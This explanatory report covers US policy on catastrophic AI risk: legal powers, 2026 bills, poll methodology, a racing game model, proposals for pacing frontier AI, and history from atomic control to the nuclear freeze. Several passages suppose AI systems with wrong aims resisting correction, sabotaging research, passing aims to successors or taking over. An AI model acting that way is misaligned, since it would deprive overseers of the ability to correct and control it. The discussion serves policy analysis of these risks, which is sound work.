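# The US Government, Public Opinion and Policy on Catastrophic AI Risk

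## Background: who makes AI policy in Washington and how opinion is measured

American policy on catastrophic AI risk consists of the laws, presidential orders and agency rules meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The extreme case, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, is called existential risk. The policy concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. In early December 2026 it still consisted of only a few state statutes, some presidential orders, and several bills in Congress that had not become law.

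For the United States to adopt lasting policy aimed at AI catastrophe, officials would, at a minimum, have to take the danger seriously enough to spend time on it, and someone would need a workable proposal ready. Whoever adopted the policy would need the legal power to do so, and their successors would have to leave it in place. The public might influence all of these conditions or none of them. People can hold firm views about AI that never affect how they vote, and officials can act on a danger that few voters think about.

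Researchers disagree about whether the danger is real. Those who expect catastrophe point out that companies train a model until it scores well but have no reliable way to check what aims the training has produced. They argue that a system far more capable than people, with the wrong aims, would have reason to resist correction. If AI systems also designed and trained their successors (automated AI research), people would have less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

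People who do not expect catastrophe reply that skill at software or mathematics falls short of power over the physical world, where factories, laboratories and armies change slowly. They expect faults to appear first as small failures that developers and regulators can fix, as happened with earlier technologies. Much of the dispute is about whether serious failures will come early enough, and be small enough, to learn from.

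### Informing, delaying and slowing

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach given levels of capability. A policy affects timelines if it changes when AI reaches those levels, and many policies that politicians describe as AI safety policy would not change this.

Some AI policies provide information without delaying more capable models. One example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (a text that lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing it) from June 2026. Under it, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to third-party audits, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan explained in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The law could cause a delay only if a developer's own plan promised to hold back a dangerous model, since the developer would have to follow that plan.

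Other measures would delay the release of models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime in which developers need government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company waiting for its licence could still use the model internally, perhaps to help build the next one, so the delay might barely slow AI development. It might slow development somewhat if the company needed sales of the model to pay for compute, the computing power used to train and run its models.

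A few proposals would slow AI development itself. People in this debate call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI becomes more capable, by anything from a speed limit to a temporary halt. The clearest example is the SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, the power to make companies set and keep to limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026).

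Bills can also change category while keeping their name. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, it centred on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The version Representative Lori Trahan put forward by early December would also let the government block dangerous models, though it still contains no binding federal safety standards. A politician or poll respondent who favours "AI regulation" may therefore mean any of several kinds.

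### Who can do what

The president's quickest tool is the executive order, a written directive that can have the force of law. Neither the Constitution nor any statute grants a general power to issue one. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service primer, an order's legal effect comes from either the president's constitutional powers or a power that Congress has delegated.

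A president can give orders to the executive branch, but usually needs a statute to give them to a private firm. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models directed the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to help set up a clearinghouse for fixing software vulnerabilities. It only asked companies to share new models for up to 30 days before wider release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). His order of 29 September 2026, which made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI, was also an instruction to agencies (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

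Executive orders are quick to issue because so few people have to agree. Under a procedure that President Kennedy laid down in 1962, a draft goes to the White House budget office, which circulates it among interested agencies. The draft then goes to Justice Department lawyers and back to the president. The process commonly takes at least three drafts and three rounds of comment. But a president can skip it without legal penalty, and Richards notes that presidents have issued significant orders that way. The president also does not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that courts cannot directly review the president's own actions under that act.

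Revoking an order is just as easy. An order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but a later president can normally revoke it immediately with a new order, without consulting Congress or the courts. In April 1992, for example, President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees did not have to join a union. President Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, President George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and President Obama revoked it again in January 2009, each within a month of taking office. A limit on AI development that had to last a decade would be very vulnerable to similar reversals if it were set by executive order.

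Congress can make more durable policy, since only a later statute can alter a statute. Congress is also needed to create a licensing regime with penalties, make developers liable in new ways, or fund a new regulator. But legislating is slow. A bill must pass both chambers in identical form and then get the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A law's provisions can also take months to start. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other provisions would start only after 18 months.

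Congress can also cancel an order that rests on powers Congress delegated, or refuse to fund the work the order requires. It seldom does, because a president who likes the order will veto a bill that blocks it. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

Agencies carry out what presidents and Congress decide, and they supply most of the detail. The Great American AI Act, for instance, would authorise the Commerce Secretary to write rules setting minimum quality standards. Agencies are also less secure without a basis in statute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, and the House draft would write it into statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Until Congress does that, a later secretary could presumably close it.

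Courts can block a policy, though they cannot start one. They sometimes act within days, as a federal judge did with President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship (National Constitution Center, *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders*). Judges often use a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Under this test, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

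Richards observes that presidents also generally get more leeway on national security and foreign affairs than on domestic matters. In 1996 an appeals court struck down an order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced strikers. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel to the United States, under a broadly worded immigration statute. This difference gives a president who wants to act on AI a legal reason, besides the political ones, to securitise it, which means treating it as a threat to national survival that justifies exceptional measures.

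States can regulate companies that do business within their borders unless a federal rule displaces the state one (preemption). So far, state frontier AI laws have focused on disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared three bills, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan proposal, and found that each would require major developers to publish protocols for assessing risk, reducing it and securing their models. California and New York have since enacted theirs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes such published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus.

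The legal definitions are narrower than the everyday idea of catastrophe. Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk must involve death, serious injury or property damage from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the federal draft drops this condition. The draft would also override some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Disagreement over who should regulate AI can defeat a bill even when its safety provisions have support.

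### How to read a poll

In December 2023 *The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news but was almost certainly wrong (Undark, *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, 2024). When the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit polling organisation, studied the same subject with a different kind of sample, it found very few young people who denied the Holocaust (Good Authority, *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*).

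YouGov used an opt-in panel, whose members sign up themselves, often through online advertisements or for rewards. Pew used a probability sample, for which researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as the Post Office's file of home addresses. In 2021 Pew compared the two methods by giving one questionnaire to 29,937 adults in six samples, three of each type, and checking the answers against 28 facts known from government data. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gives an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

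Pew attributed much of the error in opt-in polls to "bogus respondents" who say yes to almost anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. These respondents distort the results more when few people would truthfully answer yes. Suppose 8% of a sample always says yes. If 3% of the other respondents hold a belief, the poll will report about 11%, and if 60% of them hold it, the poll will report about 63%. Opt-in polls are therefore poor at estimating how many people hold an unusual belief, but tolerable for checking whether a large majority holds a common one.

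Enns and Marshall (2026) dispute this ranking of methods in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that a random sample is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. They disclose that they work for Verasight, a survey firm that conducts both kinds of poll. Pew's own data give their argument some support. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point. People who agree to join a panel are more civically engaged than those who refuse, even when the invitations are sent at random.

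The margin of error reported with most polls covers only random sampling error, which is much less than readers tend to assume. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With an even split, that is about 3 points either way for 1,000 people and 6 for a subgroup of 250. The margin for the change between two polls of 1,000 is more than 4 points, so a 3-point rise may be due to chance. Pew's samples had about 5,000 people each, for a margin of roughly 1.4 points, but the opt-in samples still missed by 5.8 points on average.

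Change in public opinion over time is hard to measure because pollsters rarely repeat their questions. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies but still reported a lack of data tracking opinion over the years. Two YouGov series are among the few exceptions, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). In one, YouGov has asked working Americans since 2021 how worried they are that their own work could be automated. In the other, it asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

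Repeating a question is useful even on an opt-in panel, because if the panel has the same bias each time, the trend can be about right when the level is wrong. But the jobs series includes only 460 to 568 American workers per wave, and in a random sample of that size, a change from one wave to the next would have to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant.

Comparing two different one-off polls is riskier, because the wording may have changed as well as public opinion. Americans are divided when pollsters make them choose between saying AI does "more harm" and "more good". When one 2023 poll also let them answer that it does equal harm and good, the largest group chose that answer.

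Salience, which is separate from opinion, is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter may tell a pollster that the government should slow AI down and then choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, or by having them rank AI against other concerns. A direct question about AI raises the subject with people who may not have thought about it for weeks, so even a large majority on such a question is weak evidence that any politician will be hurt politically by ignoring the issue.

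## Why slowing AI is thought to need the federal government

People who want frontier AI slowed usually appeal to the US government. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort on tools for pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published the following week. The argument for appealing to the government as well as the companies has several steps.

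One reason is that the federal government has jurisdiction over most of the companies that could build the next frontier model, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, is also American, although factories in Taiwan make the chips. The government already restricts which countries can buy them.

Competition makes it hard for those companies to slow down by themselves. A company that slows alone loses customers and staff to rivals that carry on, and the danger hardly shrinks. The companies could agree to slow down together, but that could draw antitrust scrutiny, because competitors who agree to hold back a product usually do it to raise prices. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reports that fear of antitrust enforcement has kept AI companies from cooperating on safety.

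Even under a lawful agreement, each company would be tempted to cheat in secret, and no company has the right to search a competitor's data centres. A government can demand records and punish those who falsify them. Only the federal government can bargain with China, because the Constitution bars states from making treaties. Without China's participation, a slowdown could safely last only as long as the American lead.

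OpenAI accepts part of this argument, even though it has a lot to lose. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for federal law, the company writes that democratic processes, not any single lab, company or interest group, should decide the pace of AI innovation.

### The companies' problem as a game

A simple game shows why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 100, and each must choose to pace or race. If they choose the same, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it takes 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe would destroy the market's entire value, and its probability is 10% if both pace, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. Each company's payoff is its market share multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The numbers are invented for illustration.

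| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 15, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 15 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B paces, A gets 45 by pacing and 60 by racing. If B races, A gets 15 by pacing and 30 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 30 each, though each would have got 45 if both had paced. This happens because a company that races keeps all the extra market share but bears only part of the extra danger. The table also leaves out the public, who share the danger and get none of the market.

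Racing gains a company 15 in either column. If a government fines any company it catches racing, pacing becomes the better choice once the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds 15. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of just over 30 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 150, which is more than the entire market is worth. Harsh penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection only up to a point. The AI Futures Project proposes a similar trade-off, in which harsh penalties might make interviews with whistleblowers enough to check how companies use their compute, though it would prefer to have auditors inside the companies.

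The result depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if one company races and 60% if both do. A lone racer then gets 40, less than the 45 it would get if both paced, so each company would rather pace if it were sure the other would too. Each would still race if the other did, since racing would then yield 20 instead of 10. These companies need reliable information about each other more than they need punishment, and an outside auditor might be able to provide that information without a new law.

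### The powers Washington already holds

No existing statute plainly allows an official to order an American company to stop a training run, though several come close. Bullock and colleagues surveyed these statutes and concluded that they could support parts of a system for tracking and licensing frontier models, but not all of it. According to Just Security, courts would probably move quickly to block a mandatory licensing system that was not authorized by statute.

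The most important law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national defence. Congress has since widened the definition of "national defense" several times. One section allows the president to demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, used this section to make developers report on their training runs, their safety tests and the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Bullock and colleagues find the legal arguments against this use weak, but note that earlier administrations had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of an industry. The section would let the government find out about a training run, but gives it no power to stop one.

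Title I of the act goes further, allowing the president to put government contracts ahead of private ones and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the Commerce Department could reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of frontier training. Bullock and colleagues call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. By their account, no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the pandemic the government used the priority power to increase production of masks and ventilators rather than to restrict anything. According to Lawfare, these powers fit AI awkwardly because Congress designed them for steel mills and tank factories.

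These powers are already limited, and they may shrink. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a president who uses Title I must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot get it otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would confine the priority power to declared emergencies. Most of the Defense Production Act is also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap spending law, moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The president signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

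The section of the Defense Production Act most useful for pacing AI has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues think it could cover an agreement to pause, or to set a common pace for the growth of training runs. A willing president could therefore remove the antitrust obstacle without Congress, which makes it a smaller obstacle than people often suggest. But the companies would still need the president's approval, and the agreement would remain voluntary.

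Export controls are faster and have more force. The Commerce Department can immediately require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a letter, as it did in August 2022 for Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The rules also count showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a control on an unreleased model could in principle affect the foreign researchers who work on it. But it would not stop an all-American team from training the model on American chips. Software that its developer has published is also generally exempt, and courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption code because they violated free speech.

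In practice, export controls can also affect domestic users. When the administration applied them to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had to withdraw both from public access. The Center for American Progress describes the system that has emerged as "de facto licensing". But the controls affected models that already existed, and a company under such an order can keep training its next model.

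The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president who has declared an emergency to regulate or ban transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must come at least in substantial part from abroad. A president could use the act to stop a foreign company from renting American cloud computers for a training run, or to make an American developer pass a safety evaluation before selling access overseas. The act mostly doesn't cover a domestic company training a model for domestic use. Lawfare dismisses it as a basis for requiring that models be vetted. Lawfare also dismisses a 1934 communications law that allows the president to seize or close some electronic devices in an emergency.

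The federal government can influence AI companies through the contracts it awards. Courts generally uphold conditions on federal contracts if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing, a test that Bullock and colleagues describe as lenient. A contract could require a company to follow set practices in every frontier training run, or to submit large models to an audit before release. A company could avoid these conditions by giving up federal business, but that might be harder if federal contracts also barred other contractors from dealing with companies that refused the conditions. This would be a new and aggressive use of the power, but Bullock and colleagues expect courts to accept it.

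### Four proposals for pacing

The AI Futures Project published four options for pacing AI development in August 2026 and called them tentative. It thinks the government could start pacing with almost no preparation, although some of the options might need Congress to act. It suggests starting with the simplest option and moving towards ones that would work better but are harder to run.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers (inference). Companies would keep earning revenue but have no compute left for training. They could still prepare data for later training and find cheaper ways to run existing models, so the group sees a pause as a stopgap.

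Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for certain uses would allow some development to continue. A company might have to spend 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies could cheat by passing off other research as safety research, and the group doubts that a regulator could reliably tell the difference. It would therefore make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from everything they run on the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use.

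Openness might lead companies to keep their real production code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the research less relevant. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. The customer share has a loophole, because an outside firm could use a company's models to generate training data and sell the data back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy such data or train on what their customers do. When the group models the policy, it assumes that the useful ideas leaking from safety research are equivalent to another 5% of compute for capabilities, so the effective share is about 10%.

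A ban on using recent models for AI research is an alternative to the compute shares. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, which is the group's best guess for the period. The rule would have little effect if AI sped up research only slightly and a large effect if research became largely automated, so people who doubt that automated research will take off have less reason to object. It would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own aims to its successor. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research.

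A risk ceiling would regulate the danger directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a set limit. The group likes this option best in principle because it rewards any measure that reduces risk. A company could meet the limit by using a safer but less efficient design or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving.

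The group's example limit is about a 1% risk of takeover per company per month. It supposes that three companies at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. That makes 54 company-months, and a 1% risk in each adds up to 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. That is close to the 40% or so the group expects with regulation, compared with 75% without it. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. The group admits that even 1% is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The group's probabilities are guesses, and the assessors would have no past takeovers to check their own estimates against.

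The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would do much good now, but all want to try moderate pacing now so that the institutions are ready.

### Would China win?

The most common objection to slowing AI is that China would overtake the United States. President Trump made a version of it in May 2026 when he postponed an order on reviewing models before release. According to Lawfare, he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

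The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by 4 to 8 months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies Chinese companies would progress at one third to two thirds of their present speed. The estimate assumes that they depend on American work, because they train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use algorithms that American researchers discover. A halt would cut off the supply of new models and algorithms. If Chinese companies depend on American work less than that, domestic pacing would give the United States less than a year before China caught up.

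The delay from an international agreement would not be limited by the size of the lead, and the group thinks it could last years, potentially decades. The argument for federal action therefore relies heavily on the power to negotiate. At least one other government would have to consent, and inspections would have to work even if a state tried to cheat. The agreement would also need a plan in case it collapsed, because companies could then use the chips it had kept idle to make a burst of very fast progress.

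The group also argues that China might slow down too, because it wants AI to be safe as well. If China did not, the United States could speed up again before China pulled ahead, and the experience of slowing down at home would help with any later agreement. The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to build a very powerful system, China might soon steal it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most.

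The point about theft is more persuasive than the hope that China will follow, because it doesn't depend on Beijing's goodwill. But it holds only if companies use the time to improve their security. The plan to speed up again also assumes that American officials would know how close China was. And a long slowdown now could use up lead time that would be more useful later. The group expects extra time to be most valuable late in the process, when AI systems are powerful enough both to be dangerous and to help with safety research.

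### Could anyone else do it?

The AI Futures Project itself thinks that coordination among companies, or enforcement by a state government, might be enough for some of its proposals.

Companies could let in the same outside assessors and each slow down a little as long as the others did. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, already does some of this assessment, examining several companies' risks with their consent. Cooperation is easier when companies compete repeatedly, because a company that races this year can expect its rivals to respond next year. But one defection could send everyone back to racing. Repeated competition also helps less if a company believes that a short lead in automated research would settle the contest, since its rivals might then have no chance to respond.

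A state government can punish companies for cheating, which is not possible under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, which could in principle require audits or limit how companies there use their compute. But Congress could override such a law, and companies could move some of the work elsewhere. California also cannot control chip exports or make an agreement with China.

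The European Union can set conditions for companies that sell models in Europe, and OpenAI points out that American companies have signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. But the EU has much less power over a model that a company uses only in its own American offices to build its next model, which is the activity a slowdown would most need to cover. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where companies make the leading chips and the machines that print them, could slow all AI developers by restricting supply. Both rely on the United States for their security, so they would be unlikely to do this against Washington's wishes.

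The claim that only the federal government can slow AI is therefore too strong for a brief or partial slowdown. It is much more convincing for a slowdown that covers companies' internal research and lasts more than about a year, because that would probably have to include China.

### Capture and punishment

Companies would have reason to influence a regulator with power over the pace of AI. They could press it to treat them leniently, or to write rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow.

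In its blueprint, OpenAI favours federal regulation but would keep control of its own releases. Congress would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, and large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. CAISI would also measure progress towards automated AI research, which OpenAI thinks could be the decade's most consequential safety issue. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI wants to start small because a new institution needs expertise and credibility before it takes on more. The plan would not itself slow development, although CAISI's measurements could inform a later decision to do so.

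The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would pressure risk assessors to find their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist. It proposes averaging the estimates of several assessors, which would limit the damage if a company influenced one of them. It also proposes rules about quantities an auditor can measure, such as how much compute a company uses to serve customers. A bribe to overlook a violation of such a rule would be fairly easy to expose. A risk ceiling instead depends on someone's judgement of the monthly probability of takeover, which nobody could prove was biased. The ceiling is therefore the option most exposed to capture, although the group thinks it would be the best one if officials ran it well.

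Officials could also abuse these powers by using them against companies they dislike. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, which Grantham-Philips (2026) explains in the Associated Press article *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act in what Lawfare describes as a dispute about safety guardrails. Officials also considered using an emergency law to influence who ran Nvidia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, which cites the Washington Post. The law does not let a president change a private company's personnel, but one official said it could force Nvidia to shift production.

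The government can also punish technology suppliers by ending their contracts. A June 2026 presidential memorandum allows this when a supplier repeatedly acts against administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

The same powers can reward allies. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million in funding for a gas pipeline that New York officials opposed. Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a close race, backed the pipeline and joined two cabinet secretaries for the announcement a few weeks before the midterm elections. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of defence.

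The AI Futures Project replies that a limit on compute would apply equally to every frontier company, so a government could not use the rule itself to single one out. It accepts that risk assessments would be easier to abuse. An administration could still enforce a compute limit unequally, however, for example by auditing one company harder than another.

Refusing to create pacing powers would also leave officials with the powers they have already used as threats. A new statute could give officials less discretion than they have now if it set out when the government may slow training, covered every company above a fixed threshold and gave courts clear grounds for review. Congress would have to narrow the older powers at the same time, as the House bill on the Defense Production Act would partly do, or a hostile administration would have both the old powers and the new ones.

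## 1945 to 2005: how Washington took up earlier dangers to humanity

Even a government with clear powers to slow AI would have to decide to use them. Washington has faced comparable decisions before, about atomic weapons, the nuclear arms race and asteroids. Political scientists also have general theories about what makes governments act.

### Accounts of when governments act

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known account in 1984. He argued that problems gain and lose officials' attention, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood changes, largely independently of one another. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often fleeting chance to bring these three "streams" together. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to move on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, which gives an advantage to people who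 already have a proposal. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon thought a problem often needs a push to get noticed, such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Birkland (2018), who studies how disasters change policy, considers this too broad. He reserves the term "focusing event" for something sudden and relatively rare that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm (a definition discussed in *During Disaster*, 2021). Such an event can expose a policy failure and give people who already wanted change a better argument. A danger that has produced no such event is therefore less likely to get attention, though not every disaster changes policy.

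In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a cycle in public attention. At first, only experts care about a problem. A crisis then alarms the public, which is initially enthusiastic about solving it. Enthusiasm cools as people realise what a solution would cost, and the issue ends up in what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (quoted in Cahn). If Downs was right, advocates have a short time to act, and expensive remedies are the least likely to be adopted in time. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Hogwood and a co-author, 1985) tested part of this and found that government bodies were most active during the peak of public concern or just after it.

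These accounts are compatible. They are much easier to apply to the past than to the future, because a historian can nearly always find an open policy window once a law has passed.

### Atomic energy, 1944 to 1946

In May 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill that the atomic bomb would start an arms race unless countries agreed to control it together. He gave Franklin Roosevelt the same warning that August. Bohr was among the most respected scientists alive, but the bomb was still secret and untested. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt wondered afterward whether Bohr was a security risk, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

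After Hiroshima, politicians were much more willing to listen to scientists. About thirty scientists went to Washington between October and December 1945 and gained far more influence than their number would suggest. Domestic pressure made President Truman commit the country to the principle of international control of atomic energy before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

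Congress took less than a year to settle how atomic energy would be controlled within the United States. In October 1945 supporters of the military introduced a bill to regulate it. Most rank-and-file atomic scientists opposed the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival one in December. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The case fits Kingdon's account well, since there was an obvious problem, competing bills and strong political interest. Regulating atomic energy was also easier than most regulation because the government already owned the technology, so there was no established private industry to resist.

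The international plan was ready even sooner. Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson on 7 January 1946, and its consultants, led in practice by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished the plan in about ten weeks. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, presented the plan as "a place to begin".

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone would not work. It proposed that a United Nations authority own all uranium mining and refining and carry out every activity with a military use. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across countries, so that no country would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations,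 using fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. The board of consultants did not know that this treatment was technically impossible.

Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch's version, which he presented in June 1946, left mining and refining to private industry and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, so that violators would face certain punishment. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process after giving up very little.

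The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only the United States had any. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

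Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it. The Soviet government would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to its survival. Many American officials also wanted to keep the nuclear monopoly and expected it to last. In 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Scientists who predicted a Soviet bomb within a few years were closer to the truth, but secrecy rules had kept some of them from challenging Groves during the project.

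The public did not firmly support an agreement. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic weapons, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. In February 1946 newspapers reported Soviet atomic spying, possibly after a leak from Groves. The news strengthened those who saw the bomb chiefly as a secret to guard, an early case of securitisation working against cooperation.

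### The nuclear freeze, 1980 to 1984

The fear behind the nuclear freeze campaign came mostly from government policy, not from an event like Hiroshima. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to set aside an arms treaty. President Reagan then began the largest peacetime increase in defence spending up to that time, and speculated to reporters about a limited nuclear war in Europe. In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans called nuclear war a real possibility (Cortright, 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*).

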